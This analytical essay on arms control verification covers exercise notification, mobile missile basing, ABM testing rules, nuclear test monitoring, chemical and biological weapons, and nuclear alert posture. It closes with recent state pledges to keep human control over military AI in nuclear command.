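Exempting surprise exercises from advance notice is reasonable for an army that wants to test its readiness, but it removes the warning when neighbours need it most. On 26 February 2014 Vladimir Putin ordered a surprise check of about 150,000 troops in western and central Russia, while Russian soldiers without insignia were taking control of Crimea. Other governments could see that troops were moving, but could not tell how much the troops had known beforehand or whether the drill was cover for something else.

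### The build-up around Ukraine

Before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, other countries could locate the Russian army without inspectors. Commercial satellites photographed its camps, and in the week before the invasion American officials estimated that Russia had between 169,000 and 190,000 personnel in and around Ukraine. Russia said its troops were exercising and denied that it planned to attack. French and German officials, who could see much of the same evidence, doubted until late that Russia would attack.

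The Vienna Document let governments request inspections and information about military activities. The encyclopedia article *Vienna Document* reports that Latvia planned to inspect the Bryansk and Smolensk regions in late January 2022, but Russia refused, citing COVID-19. Latvia's defence minister, Artis Pabriks, called this "a poor excuse", since the pandemic had not prevented the exercise. On 10 February, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania asked Belarus how many troops and weapons were taking part in the joint exercise on its territory.

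The U.S. Department of State's *2025 arms control treaty compliance report* (2025) still lists the resulting compliance issues as unresolved. Belarus did not give accurate and timely notice of the concentration of Russian forces, invite observers from all participating states, or consult its Baltic neighbours in good faith. Russia did not take part in the consultations Ukraine requested that February.

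A refusal can be informative, because a state that is only holding an exercise has less reason to keep inspectors out. But it is weaker evidence than it seems, because several countries had suspended inspections during the pandemic. Poland, which had no wish to shield Russia, still had an official pause in place at the end of 2024.

Inspectors could probably have established some facts, such as whether units had brought field hospitals and live ammunition. But they could not have read Putin's orders, and an army can carry out a realistic exercise and then invade with the same equipment. The failure in 2022 was mostly one of enforcement. Other states detected the build-up, but the Vienna Document, a political commitment with no legal force, gave them no way to make Russia explain it or send the troops home.

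The regime has continued without Russia, the country that most concerns its other members. Russia last supplied its annual military data in December 2021, and in January 2024 it said it would withhold the data because several states had suspended their obligations towards it. The State Department found that Armenia, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan had also failed to provide data for 2024, Uzbekistan for roughly the twenty-first year in a row. It also found that Turkmenistan had improved and had accepted every inspection.

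The Zapad exercise of September 2025 showed that a state can offer more than the rules require. Belarus roughly halved the planned number of troops, which might have put the exercise below both thresholds, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Belarus Downsizes Zapad 2025 to Reduce Escalation Risks*. Belarus still promised to notify every OSCE member and invite observers. Press reports placed American, Turkish and Hungarian officers at the exercise, although diplomats quoted by the Russian state agency TASS complained that NATO and EU members had ignored the invitation.

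Observers in Belarus saw only part of the exercise, however. Putin said that 100,000 people were taking part, most of them evidently elsewhere. A host that invites observers voluntarily can also choose what to show them, whereas the Stockholm inspectors could choose what to inspect.

In May 2026 the American diplomat Dave Haugen told the OSCE's military forum that the Vienna Document still served its purpose because conventional forces remained central to modern war (*General Statement*, 2026). He called for states to carry out their existing commitments in full. He is right about conventional forces, but the document now works best between states that have little reason to fear one another.

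### Where mobile missiles could go

START's negotiators faced a similar problem with road-mobile missiles, which the Soviet Union had built so that an enemy could not find them all. Analysts can count silos in satellite photographs, but photographs of launchers on two different roads might show the same launcher twice. The treaty therefore limited where launchers could be.

Under START, each mobile launcher had to be based in a "restricted area" of no more than five square kilometres, with at most ten launchers in each area. The owner could not build more shelters there than it needed for its declared launchers. A larger "deployment area" of up to 125,000 square kilometres, about the size of Greece, surrounded the restricted areas, and launchers could enter it for routine movements. Launchers could leave the deployment area only to move to another base or to disperse in a crisis.

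Up to seven times a year, the other side could also name a base and require the owner to display the launchers there within 12 hours. Crews drove them into the open or halfway out of their shelters, opened the shelter roofs, and left everything in view until 18 hours after the request. This gave a satellite time to pass overhead. After a dispersal exercise, which the owner had to announce, inspectors could visit the base to check that it did not have too many launchers.

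These rules let inspectors and satellites check where launchers were without following each one. An undeclared missile site was a violation, and so was a launcher found outside the permitted locations without a notified reason.

One dispute arose because Russia kept some SS-25 launchers outside their restricted areas at two bases while it was building new shelters. American officials raised the matter, and the two governments agreed on temporary locations until the shelters were ready. By 2005 the United States could report that all the launchers had moved in. The dispute was easy to resolve because both sides knew where the launchers were and neither gained much from the delay.

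In a crisis, START let either country order an "operational dispersal" to protect its forces. There was no limit on how many launchers could leave or how long they could stay away, and the country could suspend inspections and displays in the meantime. Without this right, the Soviet Union would have had to keep its missiles in known places just when it most feared an attack.

The arrangement thus verified where missiles were kept in peacetime, but both countries could move them when they thought war was near. It also revealed little about how ready the missiles were to fire, since crews could launch them from inside their garrisons.

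### Testing "in an ABM mode"

An air-defence missile is meant to shoot down aircraft, but a fast enough one with a good radar might also hit an incoming warhead. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 strictly limited missile defences, and its negotiators did not want either side to build a second, disguised defence out of air-defence equipment. Article VI therefore prohibited giving other missiles, launchers and radars the ability to counter strategic missiles, or testing them "in an ABM mode", a phrase the treaty did not define.

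In April 1972 the United States issued its own interpretation of "tested in an ABM mode". The term would cover an interceptor if, for example, it flew against a target moving like a strategic missile, or flew too high for a test against aircraft. It would also cover a radar that tracked such a target during re-entry, but not radars used for range safety or for taking measurements. The Soviet Union had not agreed to any part of this interpretation.

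The exemption soon led to a dispute. In 1973 and 1974, American sensors detected a radar from the SA-5, a Soviet air-defence system, apparently tracking strategic missiles in flight. The Soviet Union denied testing any air-defence radar in an ABM mode and said the treaty allowed such radars to be used for range safety and measurement. The same tracking could serve to collect permitted data about the test or to develop the radar's ability to guide an interceptor. The activity stopped after the United States raised the matter in the treaty's consultative commission.

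In 1978 the two governments agreed on a confidential statement that clarified the phrase and restricted the use of air-defence radars for measurement. In 1985 they agreed to restrict operating air-defence and missile-defence equipment at the same time on the same test range. Because such overlap was visible, restricting it removed some ambiguous cases, even though the tests themselves might have been innocent. The Reagan administration nevertheless judged that year that the Soviet Union had probably already violated the ban, because it had operated the two kinds of equipment together so often.

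The last attempt set numerical limits on tests. By the 1990s the United States wanted defences against shorter-range missiles, and Russia feared that these defences would also work against its long-range missiles. In September 1997 the two countries agreed not to test such defences against targets faster than five kilometres per second or with a range above 3,500 kilometres. Each side could estimate both figures by tracking a test from a distance. The agreement never took effect, and the United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002.

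This rule would still have left a gap, because an interceptor tested only against slow targets may be able to hit faster ones. But a government is unlikely to rely on a defence to protect its cities if it has never tested it against fast targets, so a ban on such tests can limit an ability that inspectors cannot measure.

Podvig and Woolf write that many early disputes between the two countries grew out of vague treaty language. They note that Paul Nitze attributed his confidence in the INF Treaty partly to its clear text, as well as to its inspections. Under the ABM Treaty's rule on where early-warning radars could stand, the position of the Krasnoyarsk radar was enough to show a violation. The treaty's rule against testing in an ABM mode was aimed more directly at the danger, but it led to years of argument about the purpose of observed tests.

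Politics also influenced how governments used the evidence. Podvig and Woolf point out that Washington publicised the Krasnoyarsk accusation shortly after announcing the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan for national missile defence that was incompatible with the same treaty. The accusation was correct, but it also gave Washington a convenient answer to the plan's critics.

### Nuclear explosions

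Nuclear tests are among the easiest forbidden acts to detect. A test lasts only a fraction of a second, and the state that conducts it may tell nobody, but the explosion sends out signals that the state cannot take back. Mayhew and colleagues mention radionuclide sensors, which detect radioactive particles and gases, as one means of monitoring the 1963 test ban.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 extended the ban to underground tests and provided for a worldwide network of 321 monitoring stations. Some stations record seismic waves in the ground, and others detect sound in the oceans or very low-frequency sound in the air. The rest sample the air for radioactive material and are supported by sixteen laboratories.

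The analysts' main difficulty is telling explosions from earthquakes. An explosion pushes outwards in all directions and mainly produces compression waves. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, which produces more shear waves. Analysts compare the strength of the two kinds of wave and estimate how deep the event was, since many earthquakes begin far deeper than anyone can drill. They cannot prove from seismic waves alone that an explosion was nuclear, because a mining company can also set off a large blast, so they look for radioactive xenon, a gas that can seep out through cracks in the rock.

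North Korea's first nuclear test, in October 2006, had a yield of less than a kiloton. The monitoring network was still under construction, but more than 20 of its seismic stations recorded the test. About two weeks later, a station at Yellowknife in northern Canada detected xenon that scientists traced to North Korea. After the North Korean test of 2009, the stations recorded clear seismic waves but detected no radioactive gas, so this stronger proof of a nuclear explosion is not always available.

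Measuring the yield of an explosion is harder than detecting one. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to test weapons above 150 kilotons, and American officials later accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit. Many seismologists disagreed, because the hard rock under the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan transmitted seismic waves more efficiently than the rock in Nevada, so a Soviet explosion looked larger than an American one of the same yield. In 1988 each country let the other's scientists measure a test on its own territory, and in 1990 they agreed on new verification rules that included on-site measurements.

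Monitors may also detect a signal without being able to tell which state caused it. In September 1979 an American satellite recorded a double flash over the southern ocean, the usual signature of a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere. A White House panel concluded that it was probably not a nuclear test, but many other scientists thought it was, and no state ever admitted to one.

The network is good at detecting the tests that would help a state most in developing a powerful new weapon, but much less reliable for very small ones. A state might muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, or keep the yield so low that the seismic waves are lost among ordinary tremors. The United States has claimed that China held a low-yield test of this kind in June 2020. The treaty provides for on-site inspections to resolve such doubts, but nobody can demand one because the treaty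 has not entered into force.

### Rules about purpose

Some treaties prohibit an object or activity only if it is intended for certain purposes. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, defines chemical weapons to include toxic chemicals and the substances used to make them, "except where intended for purposes not prohibited". This exception applies only if the types and quantities of chemicals fit those purposes. Permitted purposes include industry, medicine, protection against chemical weapons and domestic policing. The definition is broad because a list of banned chemicals would soon be out of date and many ordinary chemicals can kill.

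Inspectors cannot see intentions, so the convention adds things they can check. It lists chemicals in three schedules by danger and commercial use. States declare the plants that make or use specified amounts of these chemicals, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons compare the plants with the declarations. Inspectors can also check whether the "types and quantities" of chemicals fit a permitted purpose. For example, a laboratory may need a few grams of nerve agent to test gas masks, but not several tonnes.

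Verification has worked best for military stockpiles. By July 2023, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had destroyed all the chemical weapons they had declared, more than 70,000 tonnes, under international inspection. The agents in those stocks had few other uses, and many were already in shells and bombs.

Chlorine is difficult to police under the Chemical Weapons Convention because a cylinder of it becomes a chemical weapon only when someone intends to poison people with it. Water companies and factories use chlorine in enormous amounts, so the convention's schedules do not list it. In January 2023, investigators from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped two chlorine cylinders on the town of Douma in April 2018, killing 43 people. They relied on evidence from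 after the attack. Routine inspections of Syria's chlorine supply could not have shown which cylinders the air force would use.

The Biological Weapons Convention has a similar definition but no inspectorate. It bans biological agents "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. The State Department's 2025 assessment that Russia has an offensive programme cites modernised buildings at a former Soviet weapons institute in Sergiyev Posad, annual declarations that keep reporting "nothing new to declare", and the lack of proof that Russia dismantled what it inherited.

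That history justifies suspicion. But a state that wanted better defences against disease would also renovate a virology institute, and the public evidence does not show whether the purpose is defence or weapons. Even the State Department expresses only "concerns" about Iran's toxin research, and it suggests that complete declarations might clarify matters.

Under Section T, the weapon-design clause of the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran agreed not to simulate nuclear explosive devices on computers or to develop or use neutron sources driven by explosives. It could use certain detonation systems and high-speed cameras suitable for weapons research only if the purpose was non-nuclear, the commission that oversaw the deal approved, and the use was monitored.

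The weapon-design activities covered by Section T of the Iran nuclear deal need less space than centrifuge halls and leave few external traces. A computer model of a warhead fits on an ordinary machine, and engineers also use high-speed cameras to study many other kinds of explosion. In September 2017 Yukiya Amano, then the IAEA's director general, told Reuters that on Section T "our tools are limited". He said Iran had promised declarations or access in other parts of the deal, but he saw no such commitment in this section.

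Russia argued that the IAEA had no mandate to police Section T. The American government wanted the agency to make more use of its general right to request access to suspicious sites, including military ones. Such visits might have found a detonation chamber or an unusual camera, but they would have done little to help verify the ban on computer models unless inspectors already had good intelligence about where to look.

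### Which kinds of conduct outsiders could check

The table sorts the rules by what an outsider could observe and by whether a permitted act might look the same.

| Rule | What outsiders could observe | Permitted act that looked similar |
|---|---|---|
| Announce large exercises | Troops and tanks in the field for days or weeks | Several smaller exercises under separate commands |
| Keep mobile launchers in set areas | Launchers in the open, on request | Few in peacetime, since the owner had to give notice of dispersals |
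| Do not test air defences in an ABM mode | Missile flights and radar signals | Range safety and measurement |
| Do not explode nuclear devices | Seismic waves, sound, radioactive gas | Few, except at very low yields |
| Do not keep chemicals for use as weapons | Stockpiles, plants and munitions | Ordinary industry, for chemicals such as chlorine |
| Do not design nuclear weapons | Very little | Conventional explosives research and computing |

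States could usually verify military activity that was large, took place outdoors and lasted long enough for inspectors to reach it. A nuclear explosion does not have to last that long, because seismometers already in place record it. Requiring states to announce every large exercise in advance also helped, because an unannounced exercise was then a violation even if it was harmless, and inspectors no longer had to guess its purpose.

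Observation could not settle disputes when the permitted and forbidden acts looked alike. American sensors could easily detect the SA-5 radar and, in early 2022, the Russian army. More photographs would have improved the count of radars or tanks, but the dispute was about what their owners meant to do with them. As with the counting rule for bombers, negotiators did best when they regulated something an outsider could measure, such as a launcher's location or a target's speed. The drawback was that these rules prohibited some harmless acts and allowed some dangerous ones.

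## Why has posture been harder to verify than numbers?

New START's inspectors could count the warheads on a deployed missile, but no treaty let them establish how soon its crew could fire it. The missile is the same in both cases, so its size or design cannot explain the difference. A change of posture may happen too quickly for inspectors to catch, or a forbidden posture may look just like a permitted one. Proving that a force is in a safer posture may also make it easier to attack. Governments may also never have wanted anyone to check. These explanations can all be true at once, but a sensor that catches quick changes would not help if a government does not want a limit.

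### How long a violation lasts

Suppose a country has removed the warheads from 400 silo-based missiles and secretly puts them back on 40. Inspectors make 18 visits a year, the maximum under New START, and examine one missile each time. Assume they choose each date and missile at random, the host cannot predict their choices or hide a warhead from them, and finding one re-armed missile is enough to expose the violation.

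If the 40 missiles stay armed all year, each visit has a one in ten chance of finding one. The chance that all 18 visits miss is 0.9¹⁸, or 15 per cent, so inspectors have an 85 per cent chance of catching the violation. If the missiles are armed for only two days, inspectors must visit during those two days and pick one of the 40. The chance of that on a single visit is 0.1 × 2/365, or about one in 1,800. The chance that at least one of the 18 visits catches the violation is about 1 per cent.

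| How long the 40 missiles stay armed | Chance of detection with 18 visits a year | Visits a year needed for an 85 per cent chance |
|---|---|---|
| All year | 85% | 18 |
| Six months | 60% | 37 |
| 30 days | 14% | 230 |
| One week | 3% | About 990 |
| Two days | 1% | About 3,460 |

Inspectors would be hardly more likely to detect cheating on a larger scale. If the country re-armed all 400 missiles for two days, inspectors would still have only a 9 per cent chance of finding out, because in most years no inspection would fall on those two days.

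Continuous sensors on the silo doors would change the result. Assume that a crew has to open the door to refit a warhead, and that each sensor works independently and reports at once. Even if each sensor detected only one illicit opening in ten, the chance that at least one of the 40 openings would set off an alarm would be 1 − 0.9⁴⁰, or more than 98 per cent. That chance would be the same whether the missiles then stayed armed for two days or a year.

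Real sensors would work less well, both because the host could disconnect them and because crews open silo doors for maintenance. If crews opened each door once a month, the sensors would detect about 13 openings a day across 400 silos. The other side would need a way to tell which were for maintenance, such as advance notice backed by occasional visits.

Refitting 40 warheads in two days is also unrealistic, since Karas's estimates imply it would take weeks at least. A crew could reset a safety switch much faster, but might not have to open the door to do it. Door sensors would therefore work best when warheads have been removed, but refitting them is slower, so ordinary inspections already have more time to detect it.

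Nuclear rivals have seldom relied on continuous monitoring. The Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University in Sweden keeps a database of arms control agreements that includes 99 verified compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) uses the database to compare types of inspector. In bilateral treaties, the parties inspected each other 95 per cent of the time. Inspectors from international bodies used remote monitoring at eight to nine times the rate of inspectors sent by the parties. The United States and Russia, which would have had to agree on de-alerting, therefore had more experience with the kind of inspection that is least able to catch a short violation.

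However, speed cannot be the whole explanation. A nuclear test is over in less than a second, yet monitors detect all but the smallest because their seismometers are always running. Occasional visits can miss a brief violation, but a sensor already in place can catch it if it produces a signal. A launch-on-warning doctrine can remain in force for thirty years without becoming any easier to observe.

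### When permitted and forbidden look alike

A posture that produces no distinctive signal is a different problem. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, studied a similar difficulty with technologies that have both military and civilian uses. They examined how two properties of 24 technologies, from firearms to cyber weapons, had affected efforts to limit them.

Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. It depends on the technology's physical features, how it is developed, how armed forces deploy it, and how quickly someone could convert a civilian version into a weapon. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspectors need a closer look when the two uses look alike, and that closer look reveals more secrets unrelated to the agreement when the technology is widely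 used. Vaynman and Volpe found that the prospects for arms control were best with technologies that were easy to distinguish and had few uses, such as intercontinental missiles after about 1970. Prospects were worst with technologies that were hard to distinguish and widely used, such as drones and anti-satellite weapons.

The framework compares civilian with military uses, so it does not directly cover two postures of one missile, but some of its reasoning still applies. A missile's physical features and development history are the same whether or not it is on alert. Deployment sometimes reveals posture, as when bombers are parked beside a runway or submarines are in port. A crew may need only minutes or hours to raise a missile's readiness, whereas a factory may need months to convert from civilian to military production.

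Vaynman and Volpe's concept of integration is harder to apply to posture. They think states could accept inspectors at nuclear plants because nuclear technology is isolated from most other military activity. But launch orders travel through a command system that serves many missiles at once, so someone who learned exactly how one missile receives its orders might learn how to interrupt the orders to all of them.

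Negotiators can sometimes make two similar things look different. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on missiles, when both countries used much the same rockets and launch pads for warheads and spacecraft. American intelligence had identified the main Soviet launch facilities by 1962, but could not easily tell the missile programme from the space programme. Washington asked to inspect both, Moscow refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s missiles stood in underground silos, while space rockets had become larger and still used surface pads. American negotiators then stopped asking for inspections, and the SALT agreements followed.

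The rockets became easier to tell apart because of where each side deployed them. An agreement could create a similar difference between postures. If warheads were kept in a depot many kilometres from their missiles, inspectors could look inside a silo and easily see that the missile was unarmed. No comparable arrangement is available for the coordinates in a guidance system or for a president's instructions.

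Anti-satellite weapons are Vaynman and Volpe's main example of failure. American and Soviet talks on banning them failed three times between 1978 and 1989. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and the Soviet Union wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. In a 1984 report to Congress, the Reagan administration said that such overlaps made it "impossible to verify compliance" with a comprehensive ban, and that inspections would expose too much.

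SIPRI's *The politics of verification*, published the following year, was sceptical of the administration's argument. It cited an analysis that found many of the officials opposed any agreement on anti-satellite weapons, and it thought other analysts had made a strong case that a ban would be highly verifiable. The 1984 report is therefore weak evidence that likeness prevented a treaty. Vaynman and Volpe have better evidence from the Carter administration, which wanted a ban but whose senior officials privately concluded in 1977 that verifying one would be extremely difficult. The likeness was probably a real obstacle that later also gave opponents of a ban a convenient argument.

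Vaynman and Volpe suggest that where states cannot verify limits on AI and other new technologies, they might do better to regulate behaviour and watch for its effects. This seems to contradict the experience with nuclear posture, where behaviour was harder to check than numbers. But behaviours differ in when their effects appear. A large exercise has visible effects before it does any harm, whereas the most visible effect of a decision to use nuclear weapons is an explosion. Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that a state can respond only after the damage is done, and they consider this tolerable in some cases, but it would not be tolerable for a nuclear first strike.

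### What proof of compliance gives away

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why states keep paying for arms races when they could agree to limit weapons and let inspectors check for cheating. They argue that inspections reveal more than whether a state is complying. Inspectors looking for banned weapons at a military base, for example, may also learn how best to attack it. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off.

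Their basic model has one state that could secretly arm and another that monitors it. The first state will keep the agreement if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds within one period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the most the agreement can offer the state for complying, G is what the state gains by arming successfully instead of being caught and punished, k is the cost of the attempt, and δ discounts future benefits. The left side is what the state expects to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it expects to gain. The state loses the benefits of the agreement if its new weapons become known or if the other side discovers the effort first.

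An agreement needs a minimum level of monitoring. But inspections also improve the monitoring state's prospects in a war, and beyond some maximum level of monitoring, that state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. Inspections can support an agreement only if the minimum is no higher than the maximum.

Coe and Vaynman assume that each period is short enough to make λ small. That assumption suits the building of weapons, which takes months or years. But if a crew can re-alert a missile before the other side can respond, λ is close to one and τ(1 − λ) is close to zero, so better monitoring adds almost nothing to deterrence.

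Coe and Vaynman also find that an agreement would always be possible if inspections revealed nothing an adversary could exploit. They reason that, with perfect monitoring, a state that discovers cheating is no worse off militarily than it would be without an agreement. This reasoning is much less convincing for mutual de-alerting, because a state has already slowed its own forces by complying. Even if it learns of the cheating instantly, it starts from a weaker position than if it had never signed.

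Their historical evidence begins with Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct UN inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at sites belonging to the Special Security Office. That office had been in charge of hiding the weapons programmes and was also responsible for protecting Saddam. The United States was supporting efforts to overthrow him at the time, and the CIA had infiltrated inspection teams. On captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss the danger inspections posed to the regime. American leaders mostly took the obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons.

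Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build in an open shipyard, so spies and newspapers could monitor compliance without inspections. Limits on armies and aircraft would have required inspectors, and Britain refused them partly because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low. The First Lord of the Admiralty worried that inspections would expose the "bareness of the cupboard", which might have made the French doubt Britain's promise to defend them against Germany.

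American officials recognised the same problem early in the Cold War. In a 1951 estimate, quoted in the appendix to Coe and Vaynman's article, the CIA observed that freer inspection would leave less room for Soviet concealment but increase the risk of "sensitive disclosures by the US". In a top-secret 1963 paper, American officials judged that the Soviet Union objected to inspections mainly for military reasons, because access to its territory might reveal more targets and so help the United States destroy Soviet nuclear forces in a first strike.

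Much of this evidence consists of reasons that officials gave, in public or in private, for refusing inspections, and officials may cite national security when they have other reasons. Governments have also changed their minds about how dangerous inspections are. In the first round of talks on intermediate-range missiles, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", but it later concluded that it could not accept them on its own territory. To protect secrets, the final INF Treaty gave inspectors much narrower access. According to Coe and Vaynman, Soviet leaders decided in the second half of the 1980s that their military was resisting inspections more to hide bureaucratic incompetence than to protect military power. How dangerous an inspection seems can therefore depend on who is in power as well as on what the inspectors would see.

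Coe and Vaynman are mostly concerned with secrets that inspectors might see while checking something else. Negotiators can often find ways to hide these secrets, such as the covers that kept New START's inspectors from seeing warhead designs. This is harder with posture, because the fact inspectors want to confirm may itself be the secret.

A submarine's position is the clearest example, because continuous proof that it is staying out of range would destroy its main protection, concealment. Inspectors can count submarines in port without revealing where they go at sea. Karas's idea of making one named submarine surface would still allow an occasional check on position, and a country with a large fleet at sea might accept exposing one submarine.

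Launch procedures raise a similar problem. To prove that it could not launch within a day, a government might have to show who can give the order, which communication links carry it and how crews confirm that it is genuine. An attacker could use this information to decide which people and links to destroy first. Even if inspectors could confirm the delay without seeing the procedures, they would expose a weakness by confirming that the country could not fire for a day. An accurate report on Britain's empty stores would also have exposed a weakness.

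Secrecy does not explain every case. Confirming that missiles in silos have no warheads would reveal little beyond what START already allowed inspectors to see. In 1999 the Pentagon objected that taking missiles off alert by removing their warheads would be dangerous in a crisis, an objection that applies whether or not anyone inspects them.

### Whether governments wanted to know

Verification matters only to a government that is interested in an agreement. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that, in current rivalries, one has to ask whether both sides are open to an agreement before asking how to enforce it.

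Governments were usually unwilling to have their alert levels verified. George H. W. Bush avoided negotiations in 1991, and William Cohen wanted Russia to remain unsure whether the United States would launch on warning. START's negotiators knew how to check where mobile launchers were, but even they let each side suspend inspections while it dispersed its forces in a crisis, when the information would have mattered most.

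Coe and Vaynman's theory assumes that both sides would gain from a limit because building weapons is expensive. This is plausible for new missiles, but taking existing missiles off alert saves much less, and some proposals would have required spending on depots and extra inspections. The main benefit of taking missiles off alert would have been a lower risk of accidental war. Officials who considered that risk small, and who valued the ability to fire promptly, had little reason to look for a way to verify the change.

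Governments have sometimes asked for inspections to avoid an agreement. During the first SALT talks, Richard Nixon told American negotiators to insist on on-site inspection if the Soviet Union proposed a ban on missiles with several independently aimed warheads. SIPRI quotes the chief negotiator, Gerard Smith, who thought Nixon must have known that the Soviet Union was unlikely to accept this condition.

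Soviet officials tried to avoid inspection by offering promises instead. During the Stockholm talks of the 1980s, a writer in a Soviet military journal dismissed NATO's proposals for greater openness as legalised espionage. He wanted the nuclear powers to promise no first use and to sign a treaty renouncing force. He claimed that these commitments would make monitoring unnecessary, although no first use is the hardest promise to verify.

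Even governments that want an agreement have to decide how much doubt they can accept. Nancy Gallagher, a political scientist who has written a history of nuclear verification, argues that this decision is political. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) summarises her argument and applies it to the test-ban talks of early 1963. Both sides expected inspectors to visit the sites of some tremors that might have been underground tests. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and Washington wanted seven. They also disagreed about procedures and wording. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that summer did not ban underground tests.

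A rough calculation suggests why scientists could not settle the choice between three and seven inspections. Suppose, for illustration, that seismologists could not explain 50 tremors a year and that one of them was a secret test. Inspectors who picked tremors at random would have a 6 per cent chance of visiting the right place with three inspections and a 14 per cent chance with seven. They would do better by choosing the most suspicious tremors, but the calculation still would not show how many inspections were enough. A government has to judge how likely cheating is, how much a few secret tests would matter, and whether a modest chance of exposure would deter cheating.

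Technical evidence still limited the argument. Daley notes that muffling an explosion in an underground cavity was a real possibility, but how well it would work depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Without inventing anything, opponents of a test ban could assume the conditions that made cheating easiest, and supporters could stress how hard cheating would be in practice.

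Coe and Vaynman disagree with the emphasis on domestic politics. They think hawks can block agreements only because the trade-off is usually so severe that neither side will accept inspections thorough enough to satisfy the other's sceptics. This is partly right, since the Soviet Union did regard compulsory inspections for the test ban as espionage. But Khrushchev had already accepted three inspections a year, and four more seem unlikely to have made a tolerable risk intolerable. Gallagher's explanation therefore seems better for the last part of the 1963 disagreement, though secrecy helps explain why the numbers were so low to begin with.

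The share of arms control agreements without oversight does not show how far politics matters. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, by Wan, Tefera and colleagues, reports that nearly 40 per cent of 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 in the Alva Myrdal Centre's database had no oversight of any kind, and calls this a political choice. But states might also leave out oversight when they cannot devise it, or when any violation would be obvious anyway.

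*Trust but Quantify*, by Wan, Miars and colleagues, scores 31 agreements from 0 to 100 for the intensity of their verification. START received 59, New START 57, the INF Treaty 54 and the 2015 Iran deal 49, while the Biological Weapons Convention received 19. The four highest scores all belong to agreements that limited or eliminated countable equipment. The paper attributes the exceptions to political conditions more than to how dangerous the weapons were, but its score does not measure those conditions. The score also depends on the paper's own choice of weights, and agreements with more mechanisms score higher.

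None of this shows how often inspectors have checked posture rather than numbers. Andersson Sundén and colleagues sort the 99 mechanisms by who inspects and by what means, but not by the kind of obligation. A researcher could use the treaties to do that, but the result would show only which obligations states agreed to inspect, not which others they could have inspected if they had wanted to.

### Which explanation fits which case

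The cases differ enough that no single explanation covers them.

| Case | Main obstacle | What else mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Warheads removed from missiles in silos | Demand, because American officials did not want the missiles off alert | Time, if inspectors relied on rare visits |
| Safety switches and disabled components | Time, because crews could reverse the change within hours | Secrecy about the missile's design |
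| Missiles aimed at the ocean | Likeness, because only the stored coordinates change | Demand, because governments wanted a step that changed little |
| Submarines on modified alert at sea | Likeness, because an outsider has nothing to observe | Secrecy about positions and procedures |
| Submarines kept out of range | Secrecy, because proof reveals a position | Demand, because Russia's submarines stayed close to home |
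| Launch on warning | Likeness, because waiting requires much the same equipment | Demand, because governments valued ambiguity |
| No first use | Time, because the clearest evidence comes after the attack | Demand, because allies relied on the threat of first use |

Critics such as Bailey and Barish were too quick to treat the first case as technically hopeless, because treaties that counted warheads could not rule out a single hidden one either. The Pentagon's worry about a crisis deserves an answer, but better sensors would not resolve it.

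The INF Treaty is another reason for caution, because inspections that had seemed too dangerous in 1983 became acceptable by 1987, after changes in the procedures and in Soviet politics. According to a New Books Network summary, Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) gives political change a larger role, arguing that uncertainty caused by events such as a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control possible between adversaries.

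Claims that verification is impossible are much stronger for a submarine's alert status at sea, the coordinates in a missile's guidance system and a leader's intentions. Even a government that wanted to prove any of these to a rival would not know how. It could only change something else that the rival can see, for example by keeping the submarine in port or storing the missile's warhead elsewhere, and it would then lose some of the protection or readiness it had wanted to keep.

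## What have states promised about human control of military AI, and can it be checked?

Since 2024, governments have made several promises that people, not AI systems, will make certain military decisions. These promises are about posture, because a state can have the same missiles, drones and command centres whether its officers make the decisions or merely pass on what an AI system recommends.

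### Nuclear weapons

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024, according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). An American official told reporters that day that the two countries had never made such a statement before, according to a transcript from The American Presidency Project. Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima* (2024) reprints both governments' accounts. The Chinese account contains almost the same sentence about nuclear weapons but omits the American sentence about developing military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner".

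Both governments published the promise, but it covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. An AI system could interpret radar data, judge whether an attack was under way and draw up the president's options without breaking the promise. According to a Reuters report in BusinessLIVE (2024), it was unclear whether further talks or action would follow.

The UN General Assembly adopted broader wording on 1 December 2025. Its resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), "demands" that states maintain "human control and oversight" of their nuclear command, control and communications systems. These systems carry warnings to leaders and orders to crews, so the demand covers much more than the final decision. The Assembly also urged nuclear-weapon states to publish policies affirming that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the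 use of nuclear weapons". It asked them to report on how they carry out these policies, but only voluntarily and "without prejudice to national security".

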